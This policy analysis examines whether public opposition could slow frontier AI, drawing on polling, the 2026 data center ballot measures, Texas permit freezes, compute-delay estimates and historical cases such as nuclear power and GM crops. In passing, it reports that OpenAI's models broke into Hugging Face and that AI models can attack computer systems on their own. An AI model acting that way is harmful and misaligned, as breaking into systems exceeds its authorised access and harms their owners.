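### Keeping data centers out of town is a separate demand

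Opposition to nearby data centers is broader than support for a pause. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, and voters rejected data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures held that day. But much of this opposition has little to do with frontier AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent said higher electricity bills and only 15 percent said harms from AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates, including those about inequality and the influence of billionaires.

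Opposition to data centers also rises the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Someone who objects only to a data center in their town would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, which might not slow AI at all. In CNBC's poll, most MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue, but more of them opposed a data center within 10 miles of home (40 percent) than supported one (29 percent).

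### Worried people still use AI

More than a billion people use AI, many of them in the countries where polls find the most worry. In Navigator's September survey, 55 percent of Americans used AI tools at least once a week, although 51 percent viewed AI unfavorably. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November.

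People can use today's models while wanting companies to take longer over the next ones, just as a driver can want lower speed limits and still drive to work. So the lack of a mass boycott doesn't necessarily mean the worry is shallow. Regular use is much harder to reconcile with wanting AI gone.

### How stable is the demand?

Most US adults already thought AI was moving too fast well before the alarming events of summer and autumn 2026. In February, 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. AP-NORC found 64 percent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and several chief executives called for a slowdown, so there is little sign that these events enlarged the majority.

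They may even have coincided with a slight softening. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 75 percent said "too quickly", compared with about 65 percent in AP-NORC's poll, where almost everyone chose one of the three speeds. People without a firm view may have chosen "about right" when they had no easy way to say they were unsure.

Partisanship is a bigger threat to this majority. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. By late September, after Trump had come out against slowing AI, the shares in AP-NORC's poll were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Most of the difference between the polls was among Republicans. The polls came from different pollsters and asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. But if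 Republicans are following Trump, a campaign that needs support from both parties has less time than the overall figures suggest.

Views on data centers have moved much faster. In December 2025, Navigator found that 32 percent of respondents opposed building one in their community, and nine months later it found that 58 percent did. Opinion that changes so quickly could change back, for example if companies paid for the extra electricity and bills stopped rising.

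The best-supported demand is therefore for safer AI under independent rules, even if that means slower AI. A majority also appears to favor some slowdown, and that support looks fairly durable, though the polls haven't tested whether it would hold if a slowdown had serious downsides. About half the public supports a pause, and support for a stop depends heavily on the question asked. Few people trust those in charge to deliver any of this. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39 percent of AP-NORC's respondents said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

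### Opinion outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers mixed these features in many combinations, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

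Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, an effect about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. The effect was largest in the UK, Germany and the US, and smaller in India. But the study covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not whether companies should develop frontier models more slowly. Someone who wants strict rules for police software may have no view on how fast companies should develop new models.

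The Chinese results matter most here because American opponents of a slowdown usually point to China. The 2,036 Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and Americans. They also leaned toward safety over innovation, but not clearly. If they had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. Some may also have been wary of giving answers that sounded critical of state policy.

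People in five of the study's seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. A worldwide slowdown would need an agreement between these two countries.

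## Has opposition to data centers slowed AI?

Opposition to data centers has probably delayed frontier AI by no more than a couple of weeks so far. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and several states elected governors who had called for a halt to construction. But companies had already started building most of the capacity due in 2027, so the votes will mainly affect capacity due in 2028 and later. Even then, a delay of weeks or a few months is more likely than one of years.

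### What voters refused

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted the results for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. They voted against a limit only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centers. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Bonatesta lists ten states, but Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen.

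Only about half of the 40 results directly forbid construction. Five measures ban data centers outright, 12 ban most of them or only the large ones, and three in Maine impose six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. Another four concerned plots of land in Wilmington, Ohio, apparently all for the same $6 billion project.

Some towns voted against a specific project, while others acted before anyone had proposed one. Ruddock reports that ten Ohio cities and villages wrote restrictions into their charters with help from a campaign called Conserve Ohio, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. A ban in a town where nobody planned to build delays no projects now, but it leaves developers with fewer sites later.

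The 40 results also aren't a representative sample of American towns, since many of these votes happened because opponents had organized. Other petitions never reached a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. Even a successful refusal may not last. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted four to one against rezoning the land a data center needed. The developer sued, and the township settled rather than keep fighting an opponent with far more money.

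Voters also punished officials for backing data centers. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's planned $1 billion data center there. The site could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts (GW), more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor, which is about 1 GW. Recalling officials doesn't cancel a project they have already approved, but it gives officials elsewhere a reason to reject similar projects.

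### Texas stops issuing permits, then starts again

Texas matters far more than any town to the growth of US data center capacity. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect Texas to provide close to 30 percent of the capacity that the US adds in 2028.

Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had long courted the industry. He signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015 and was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). He changed course the following summer, as rural communities pushed back. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited them. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to issue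 no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state water board finished their reviews. That order also affected developers who had hoped to avoid the grid by generating their own power.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed protections for residents. Her campaign called a temporary halt "a scam" that Abbott would probably lift right after the election. She beat him on November 3. Ten days later his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on nearby communities, and by November 16 the regulator was issuing permits again, eight weeks after the halt began. ERCOT had not planned to file its report until December 10, so the timing supports Hinojosa's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Abbott may have responded to public pressure only while he needed votes.

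Hinojosa takes office in January and could stop the permits again. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Barkin and colleagues expect any new rules to take effect in late summer. A freeze that began in late January would last about four months if it ended with the session, or about seven if it ended when the rules took effect. Democrats won the Texas House but not the state senate, so Hinojosa needs Republican votes for the laws she wants. A deadlock could prolong the freeze or force her to abandon it. Developers have about two months to get permits before a freeze could begin. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that no single state office decides whether a project goes ahead.

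Other states may follow. Ruddock reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have called for pauses, and Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, also lists Ohio's governor-elect. The change of governor could matter in Maine, where the outgoing governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Oregon acted before the election, on October 9, when it extended an earlier freeze on state land to air and water-discharge permits, until July 2027.

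### Does it matter why people object?

Most of the complaints were about data centers' local effects. In a speech quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), Hinojosa accused the industry of "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity". Many newer sites recycle their cooling water, so Gradient Flow considers electricity the more substantial problem. Neighbors also dislike the noise and the loss of farmland.

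Others resented the deals. Ruddock cites research that puts the cost of Texas's tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion, and quotes an organizer who says rural Texans noticed that officials were giving billions to data centers while closing local schools for lack of money. Nondisclosure agreements sometimes prevented local officials from naming the developer or saying how much power a site would use. Some people object to AI itself, or to the power of the companies behind it, but they were a small minority in the TrueDot survey.

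If opposition stops a data center from opening, no company can train a model there, whether residents were worried about extinction or their water bills. But their motive affects how long the opposition lasts. Someone who fears higher bills may drop the objection if the developer pays for the grid upgrade. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 candidates for governor in states with large building plans. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted only conditions, with both parties split about evenly. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about a pause, because a developer can meet conditions and keep building.

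Developers have begun offering credits toward household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to give up nondisclosure agreements. Companies can also offer a lot of tax revenue. Microsoft expected to pay $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. However, Gradient Flow warns that where trust is already low, a larger offer can look like an attempt to buy consent.

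People who object to AI itself are harder to win over with concessions, but a local ban doesn't give them what they want either. It blocks a data center for hospital records as well as one for training frontier models, and the frontier company can still build in the next county.

### How much capacity has opposition delayed?

The best available estimate of the delay is small. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis found about 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local restrictions but thought only 1.5 GW of it faced delay. Most of the rest either had legal protection or wouldn't need the restricted approval until after the restrictions expired. Barkin and colleagues wrote on November 1 that this broad conclusion still held, although the Texas and Oregon freezes had made the restrictions more serious.

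They expect the 20 states with the most construction to add 33.8 GW in 2027, about three-quarters of which was already under construction before the election. Losing the whole 1.5 GW would reduce that new capacity by 4.4 percent. With compute growing fourfold a year, companies would make up the difference in about 12 days.

Forecasts of how much capacity could be affected are much larger. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned in August that the Texas grid audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). After the election, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity was newly at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). But Barkin and colleagues expect the country to add only 62.2 GW in 2028. At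 that rate, 191 GW would take about three years to build, so developers could not have built most of it soon even without public opposition.

### How long could the delay become?

The share of planned capacity at risk is more useful for estimating a delay. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 percent of planned US capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers. Jassem (2026) reports in *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* that 37 percent is in states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans.

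If companies lost the entire 45 percent and compute for frontier training fell in proportion, they would have 55 percent of the compute they expected. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, they would need ln(1/0.55) / ln *g* years to catch up. With fourfold annual growth, that is 0.43 years, or about five months.

Training compute for leading models grew roughly fourfold a year in the first half of the 2020s, but that rate may be too high to assume for the next few years. Barkin and colleagues' figures imply that the US will add at most 1.8 times as much data center power in 2028 as in 2027. If newer chips do 50% more computing with the same power each year, which is only an assumption, compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year and the setback would be about seven months. The table gives the setback in months for other combinations.

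| Growth in compute per year | 10% lost | 30% lost | 45% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 4-fold | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 5-fold | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Slower growth makes the same loss more costly, because companies take longer to replace what they lost.

The five-month estimate is too high because of several of its assumptions. The 45 percent refers to future capacity, and companies keep what they already have. If compute would have grown from 1 unit to 4 in a year, losing 45 percent of the 3 new units leaves a total of 2.65, a setback of less than four months. The setback approaches five months only if the refusals continue year after year. Companies also build outside the United States. Barkin and colleagues expect at least 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027, so the US share is about two-thirds. Losing 45 percent of that share would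 remove 30 percent of the worldwide total, a setback of about three months.

The estimate could be too low because the formula treats the refusals as a loss of capacity after which growth continues at the old rate. If the refusals instead cut growth from fourfold to threefold a year, progress that would have taken 20 months would take 25, and the delay would grow every year. This could happen if suitable sites became steadily scarcer or if lenders lost confidence. *MIT Technology Review* found that banks had already become pickier about which projects to back, though fear of a moratorium is only one possible reason.

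### Ways around a refusal

A company that can't build in one state can try another. Gradient Flow mentions Tennessee and the Dakotas, and argues that a patchwork of local bans may change where companies build without changing the overall pace much. But moving takes time. Suppose companies moved all of the refused 45 percent, and every relocated site opened six months late. With fourfold growth, they would have 77.5 percent of the compute they expected at any time and would run about two months behind. Relocation would therefore remove more than half of the delay from the refusals.

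Moving a data center project elsewhere also gets harder as more places refuse. Texas used to be where developers went when other states made things difficult. Arcelia Martin reports in *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (2026) that developers now have to seek permission from communities there, which they largely didn't need before.

Other countries may offer land and power in return for access to the best models. A data center abroad can train the same model as one in Ohio, but American voters have no say over it. If a project moves abroad, people who opposed it because of their electricity bills could count that as a success, while people who want AI slowed could end up with less control.

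Companies can also replace old chips with new ones at their existing sites or convert other buildings, as Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has considered doing with warehouses in Texas. They can also shift compute from customers to research and training. For example, suppose a company expected 100 units of compute and planned to use 40 for research and training and 60 for its products. If it gets only 70, it can still use 40 for research and training by halving the amount for its products to 30. That would cost a lot of revenue, so few companies would do it for long, but one that feared losing the race might do it for a single important training run.

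More efficient algorithms would shorten the delay further. If they tripled what companies could do with a given amount of compute each year, fourfold growth in compute would have the effect of twelvefold growth, and a 45 percent loss would cause a delay of about three months instead of five. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a shortage could slow this progress too.

### How far do refusals reach into frontier training?

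No public report links a smaller or later training run to a refused data center. Anthropic's six-week delay came less than four weeks after the election, but the company attributed it to security and alignment work. Companies will train the next generation of models mostly in data centers that already exist or are well under construction. If one of those models proves catastrophically dangerous, most of the refusals of 2026 will have come too late to prevent it.

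Frontier companies also depend on a few enormous sites. Stanciuc describes Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW data center under construction in Texas that will mostly serve Anthropic. Its capacity is more than four times the total that SemiAnalysis thought local restrictions had delayed nationwide. A delay there would affect frontier training more than most of the 40 local votes do. Unlike a town in Ohio, a state can delay such a site by withholding permits.

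The most direct test of whether opposition slows AI will be what Hinojosa does in Texas. If a freeze delayed every new Texas site by seven months, and companies didn't build elsewhere instead, US compute would run up to seven weeks behind. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some sites already have permits. Frontier training would be set back by five months or more only if Texas, Ohio and Georgia all refused new sites for years, and the places companies turned to instead also refused them.

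## When has the public turned a technology away?

Public opposition has helped keep several technologies out of use for decades, but mainly ones that were expensive, were easy to do without or had few buyers. Technologies that already made a lot of money or mattered in war have usually survived opposition. Since 2023 AI has become more like the technologies that survived in most respects, although opponents can now refuse its data centers.

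Grace lists valuable technologies that she guesses societies have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified (GM) food, human cloning, new recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). She concludes that people often slow a technology on purpose, even when their caution is probably excessive. But a technology can face protests and also lack customers, so it takes a closer look to tell which one stopped it.

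### US nuclear power

The antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in America", according to Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*. Opponents fought plants through licensing hearings, courts and local politics. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, and after 1979 the federal regulator approved no new construction for three decades. But existing reactors kept running and still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity.

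Economic conditions caused much of the decline of nuclear power in the United States, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut this to about 3 percent. Over ten years, demand doubles at 7 percent but grows by only about a third at 3 percent, so a utility planning a decade ahead needed about a third of the new capacity it had expected. By 1975 utilities had about twice the spare capacity they wanted. Interest rates then peaked at around 20 percent, which hurt nuclear plants badly because most of their cost comes before they sell any power.

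US utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of the cancellations came before 1979, so the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March can't have caused those. Poberejsky and Gex (*The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, 2024) blame the accident for halting the growth of the US fleet, but the last order came a year before it.

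That rules out the accident as the cause, but not the movement against nuclear power, which was older. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by Grace's research group, dates the American refusal from 1964, when opponents defeated a plant at Bodega Bay in California. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that from about 1970 regulation and public opposition raised costs both directly and by reducing the number of plants, which left builders with less of the practice that normally makes a technology cheaper. It estimates that safety oversight made US plants ten times as expensive to build. If so, opposition caused much of the rise in costs. But costs also rose in France, which had no comparable accident and where reactors were more acceptable.

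Slow growth in electricity demand and high interest rates are enough to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Public opposition probably did more to keep utilities from ordering them again, because it helped make reactors slow and expensive to build.

The opponents also had rich allies. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional campaigns. Members of Congress who received more of this money tended to vote against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not to speak about other safety issues. It is hard to name an industry of similar wealth that would gain from slower AI.

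America's refusal of nuclear power is now weakening. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy in 2025. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade, and in November it issued its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor. AI is part of the reason. WDEF's *US issues first commercial construction permit for a nuclear reactor in years* reports that Bill Gates, who backs the reactor approved in March, is considering nuclear power for data centers. But costs remain high, according to *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026), and 53 percent of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area.

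### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Public opposition explains more of Europe's refusal to grow GM crops. The EU has approved only one for planting, a corn called MON810 that makes its own insecticide, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025). Spanish farmers have planted this kind of corn since 1998, and Spain has about 95 percent of the EU's GM crop area.

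Most of the refusals came from national governments. By 2012 seven of them, including France and Germany, had banned planting GM corn, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Henard, Rehder and Williams, 2012). Governments also resisted approvals at EU level, where *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* (Cohen, 2007) counted more than 35 GM products still awaiting approval. Retailers followed their customers' preferences, and *USDA* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021) describes major supermarkets that advertise that they carry only non-GM products.

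These accounts all come from the US Department of Agriculture, which promotes American farm exports and had little sympathy for the opponents. Even so, cost is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since governments would have had little need to ban a crop that no farmer wanted to plant. Weak consumer demand mattered, but it was largely another form of the same opposition.

Europeans refused to grow GM crops but still used them. Henard and colleagues reported that the EU's livestock farmers depended on 32 million tons of imported soy products a year, nearly all from GM varieties grown in Argentina, Brazil and the United States. A country could similarly keep out data centers while buying access to frontier models trained elsewhere, which would do little to slow AI.

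The EU adopted lighter rules for some gene-edited plants in 2026. They entered into force on July 16, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), and will apply two years later. Member states may still ban the planting of a second category of gene-edited crops, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* explains. Older kinds of GM crops remain under the stricter rules, nearly three decades after the refusal began.

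### Human cloning and the supersonic airliner

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and many countries later made it a crime. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child. Grace finds it notable that countries, without explicitly coordinating, have held back from cloning and genetically altering people. She mentions that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

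Public opposition was probably the main reason human cloning was stopped, but it had little to overcome. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, so trying to clone people would have meant many failed pregnancies. Most infertile couples had other treatments, and no large company lost a market when governments banned human cloning.

Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it. Boeing was developing the plane mostly with federal money, and opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. No American company has flown passengers at supersonic speed since.

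Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde. Only their national airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003, so weak demand would probably have hurt the American plane too. But noise complaints had led the US to ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which closed many of the routes that could have made such planes profitable. President Trump ordered the ban repealed in 2025.

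The airliner was unusually easy to stop because Boeing relied on federal money, and opponents only had to defeat a spending bill. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them, which is much harder than refusing to fund a project.

### Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That year, voters supported a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favor. That autumn the US began placing new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election a year later, carrying 49 states.

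The campaign may have encouraged Reagan to negotiate, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles under mutual inspection. But neither country stopped building nuclear weapons when the campaign asked them to. The state referendums were advisory, like some of the 2026 votes on data centers. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently voted for Reagan anyway.

Governments sometimes give up weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. They often did so because of cost, infighting or diplomacy. Maas finds only a few cases of restraint that seem to reflect concerns such as risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

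Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, despite decades of worry about climate change. Campaigners have blocked pipelines, and several governments have banned fracking, but world consumption kept growing. Until solar and wind power became cheap, giving up fossil fuels meant giving up most heating, transport and electricity. The industry could also outspend its opponents on lobbying.

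### How does AI compare?

The table gives rough ratings for each technology at the time when people opposed it.

| | Visible sites | Substitutes | Entrenched | Private profit | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Coal, gas | Partly | Modest | Low |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Ordinary crops | No | Moderate | None |
| Human cloning | No | Fertility treatment | No | Low | None |
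| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Ordinary jets | No | Doubtful | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | Some | None | Yes | Moderate | Very high |
| Fossil fuels | Yes | Few until recently | Very | Very high | High |
| AI in 2023 | Few noticed | People, older software | Barely | Mostly hoped for | Uncertain |
| AI in 2026 | Yes | Existing models | Widely | Very high | High |

The technologies the public refused tended to have substitutes and to be less entrenched than the others. People could refuse a supersonic airliner, for example, and still fly to London on a slower plane. Having visible sites doesn't distinguish the two groups, since coal plants are as easy to find as reactors. Six hand-picked cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since the profitable technologies also tend to be entrenched.

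AI has become more visible since 2023, when few Americans had an opinion about data centers. This helps opponents find a target, though not always the right one. AI Impacts notes that a data center training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

AI is more like the technologies the public has refused than its usefulness suggests, because people have a substitute for each new model. Those who object to the next model can keep using the current one, just as Americans turned away new reactors and kept the old ones running. But the current model is not an adequate substitute for a company or an army whose rival has a better one.

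The other three features have changed in ways that make refusal less likely. More than a billion people now use AI. In 2023, AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and by November 2026 Anthropic's employees alone held a stake worth more than twice that. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI models can attack computer systems on their own, an ability that any military would want.

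In 2022 Maas listed several features that had helped states give up a technology and that AI lacked or had only weakly. One was public aversion, and the public has since become averse to AI. Another was a long period of development without profitable uses, and in this respect AI resembles the technologies states gave up less now than it did in 2022.

AI Impacts gives another reason why a success like the one against nuclear power might not be enough. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so each reactor that opponents stop removes some risk. Italians could avoid living near reactors by banning nuclear power, even while France kept building them. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, rejecting the technology in nine countries out of ten might not protect anyone.

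### Could stigma do more than regulation?

Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He expected a backlash once AI took people's jobs, produced disturbing sexual content or helped someone commit mass violence. If the public came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends, partners and respect, and many would move to other well-paid work, such as cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons companies, and banks, suppliers and landlords would avoid them for fear of sharing the stigma.

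Miller favors stigma over law partly because regulators can miss a secret project, while people who think the work is evil will report their neighbors and colleagues for doing it. He also thinks stigma makes laws easier to pass, as with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Conversely, American cannabis laws loosened as disapproval faded. He considers AI researchers especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to admiration.

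By late 2026 the public had soured on AI companies, as Miller expected, but the companies had not lost investors or talent. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering in November. Banks' growing caution about data centers may reflect fear of a moratorium more than fear of disgrace. Anthropic has grown from a few hundred employees in 2023 to thousands, and their average stake of more than $40 million compensates them well for any disapproval. A researcher willing to give up $1 million to avoid being shunned would be giving up less than a fortieth of the average stake.

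Distrust is also much weaker than stigma. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but many of those same Americans use AI every week, and it is hard to shun someone for making a tool that you use. The insiders who resigned over safety seem to have done so because of their own fears, not because their friends disowned them.

European research on GM crops is a closer test of the claim about talent. In 2008 the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service reported that political pressure had forced many scientists to drop their projects or move abroad, particularly to the United States. So hostility can drive researchers out of a field, but some will continue their work in a friendlier country. Miller accepts that the stigma would have to be global to work.

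Stigma can hold back research when a field is small, as it did with geoengineering. Scientists avoided the subject for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

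Miller expected job losses to cause a backlash in roughly 5 to 20 years, between about 2028 and 2043, so the evidence from 2026 doesn't refute him. A wave of layoffs could still turn dislike into something harsher.

### How far can the cases be trusted?

Searching for refused technologies can turn up examples but can't show how common refusal is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes its method as brainstorming, asking others and searching related writing for possible cases, then choosing a promising one to study. Fifteen refusals would be half of all cases if 30 technologies had faced serious opposition, but only 1 percent if 1,500 had. When AI Impacts last updated its list in 2023, it had investigated only three of the cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It marks the others as merely plausible.

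Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People tend to remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. Few have heard, for example, of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so we can't use these cases to estimate the odds for AI.

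The refused technologies may also have been less tempting to companies than their total value suggests. AI Impacts values the benefits of its three cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but much of that would have gone to the public. A utility that replaces coal with nuclear power can't charge everyone who breathes cleaner air. AI companies expect to collect far more of the value they create, which gives them a stronger reason to resist.

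The cases show that a valuable technology doesn't always go ahead. American nuclear power is probably the most useful precedent for slowing AI, because opponents made new plants harder to build when slow demand and high interest rates had already weakened the industry, and didn't need to persuade the country to give up the plants it already had. A campaign against frontier AI might likewise achieve the most after a fall in investment, when companies would find new costs and delays harder to bear.

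## How does public opposition become AI law?

Public opposition has so far helped produce laws that make AI companies publish and report more, but none that makes them develop frontier models more slowly. The November 2026 elections made a stronger federal law more likely, although President Trump can veto it.

Campaigners for a moratorium on advanced AI expect public dislike of AI to lead to one indirectly, through several steps. The public learns of the danger, and campaigners explain it to policymakers. Policymakers then see from the public's concern that it is politically safe to act. Once they also know that their colleagues want to act, they pass a moratorium. The steps can happen at the same time and make each other easier, since a congressional office listens more closely to a campaigner if constituents have been calling about the same thing.

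### How far has the chain held?

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, so public awareness is no longer the main obstacle to AI law. But few voters treat AI as their top issue.

Explaining the danger has worked on some lawmakers. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a danger that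 worries Yudkowsky much more than the average voter. Sanders was probably easy to persuade, though, because he has fought billionaires for decades. Congress had no consensus on AI that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The midterms then gave lawmakers unclear evidence of what voters wanted on AI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, thinks voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim is probably right about the voters, but Trahan's reading may matter more, because politicians act on what they believe won them the election. Within days, Democrats were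 planning many bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

Policy changes often fail even when most of the public supports them. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. When 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

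Public opposition to AI can fail to become law because politicians who share it may not know how many of their colleagues do too. Suppose 60 senators privately want to slow AI, but each will say so only if at least 20 others will. If none of them is sure that 20 others will, all 60 stay silent, and their silence looks like opposition to slowing AI. A secret poll of senators wouldn't solve this if each read the result alone, because each also has to know that the others have read it. Economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

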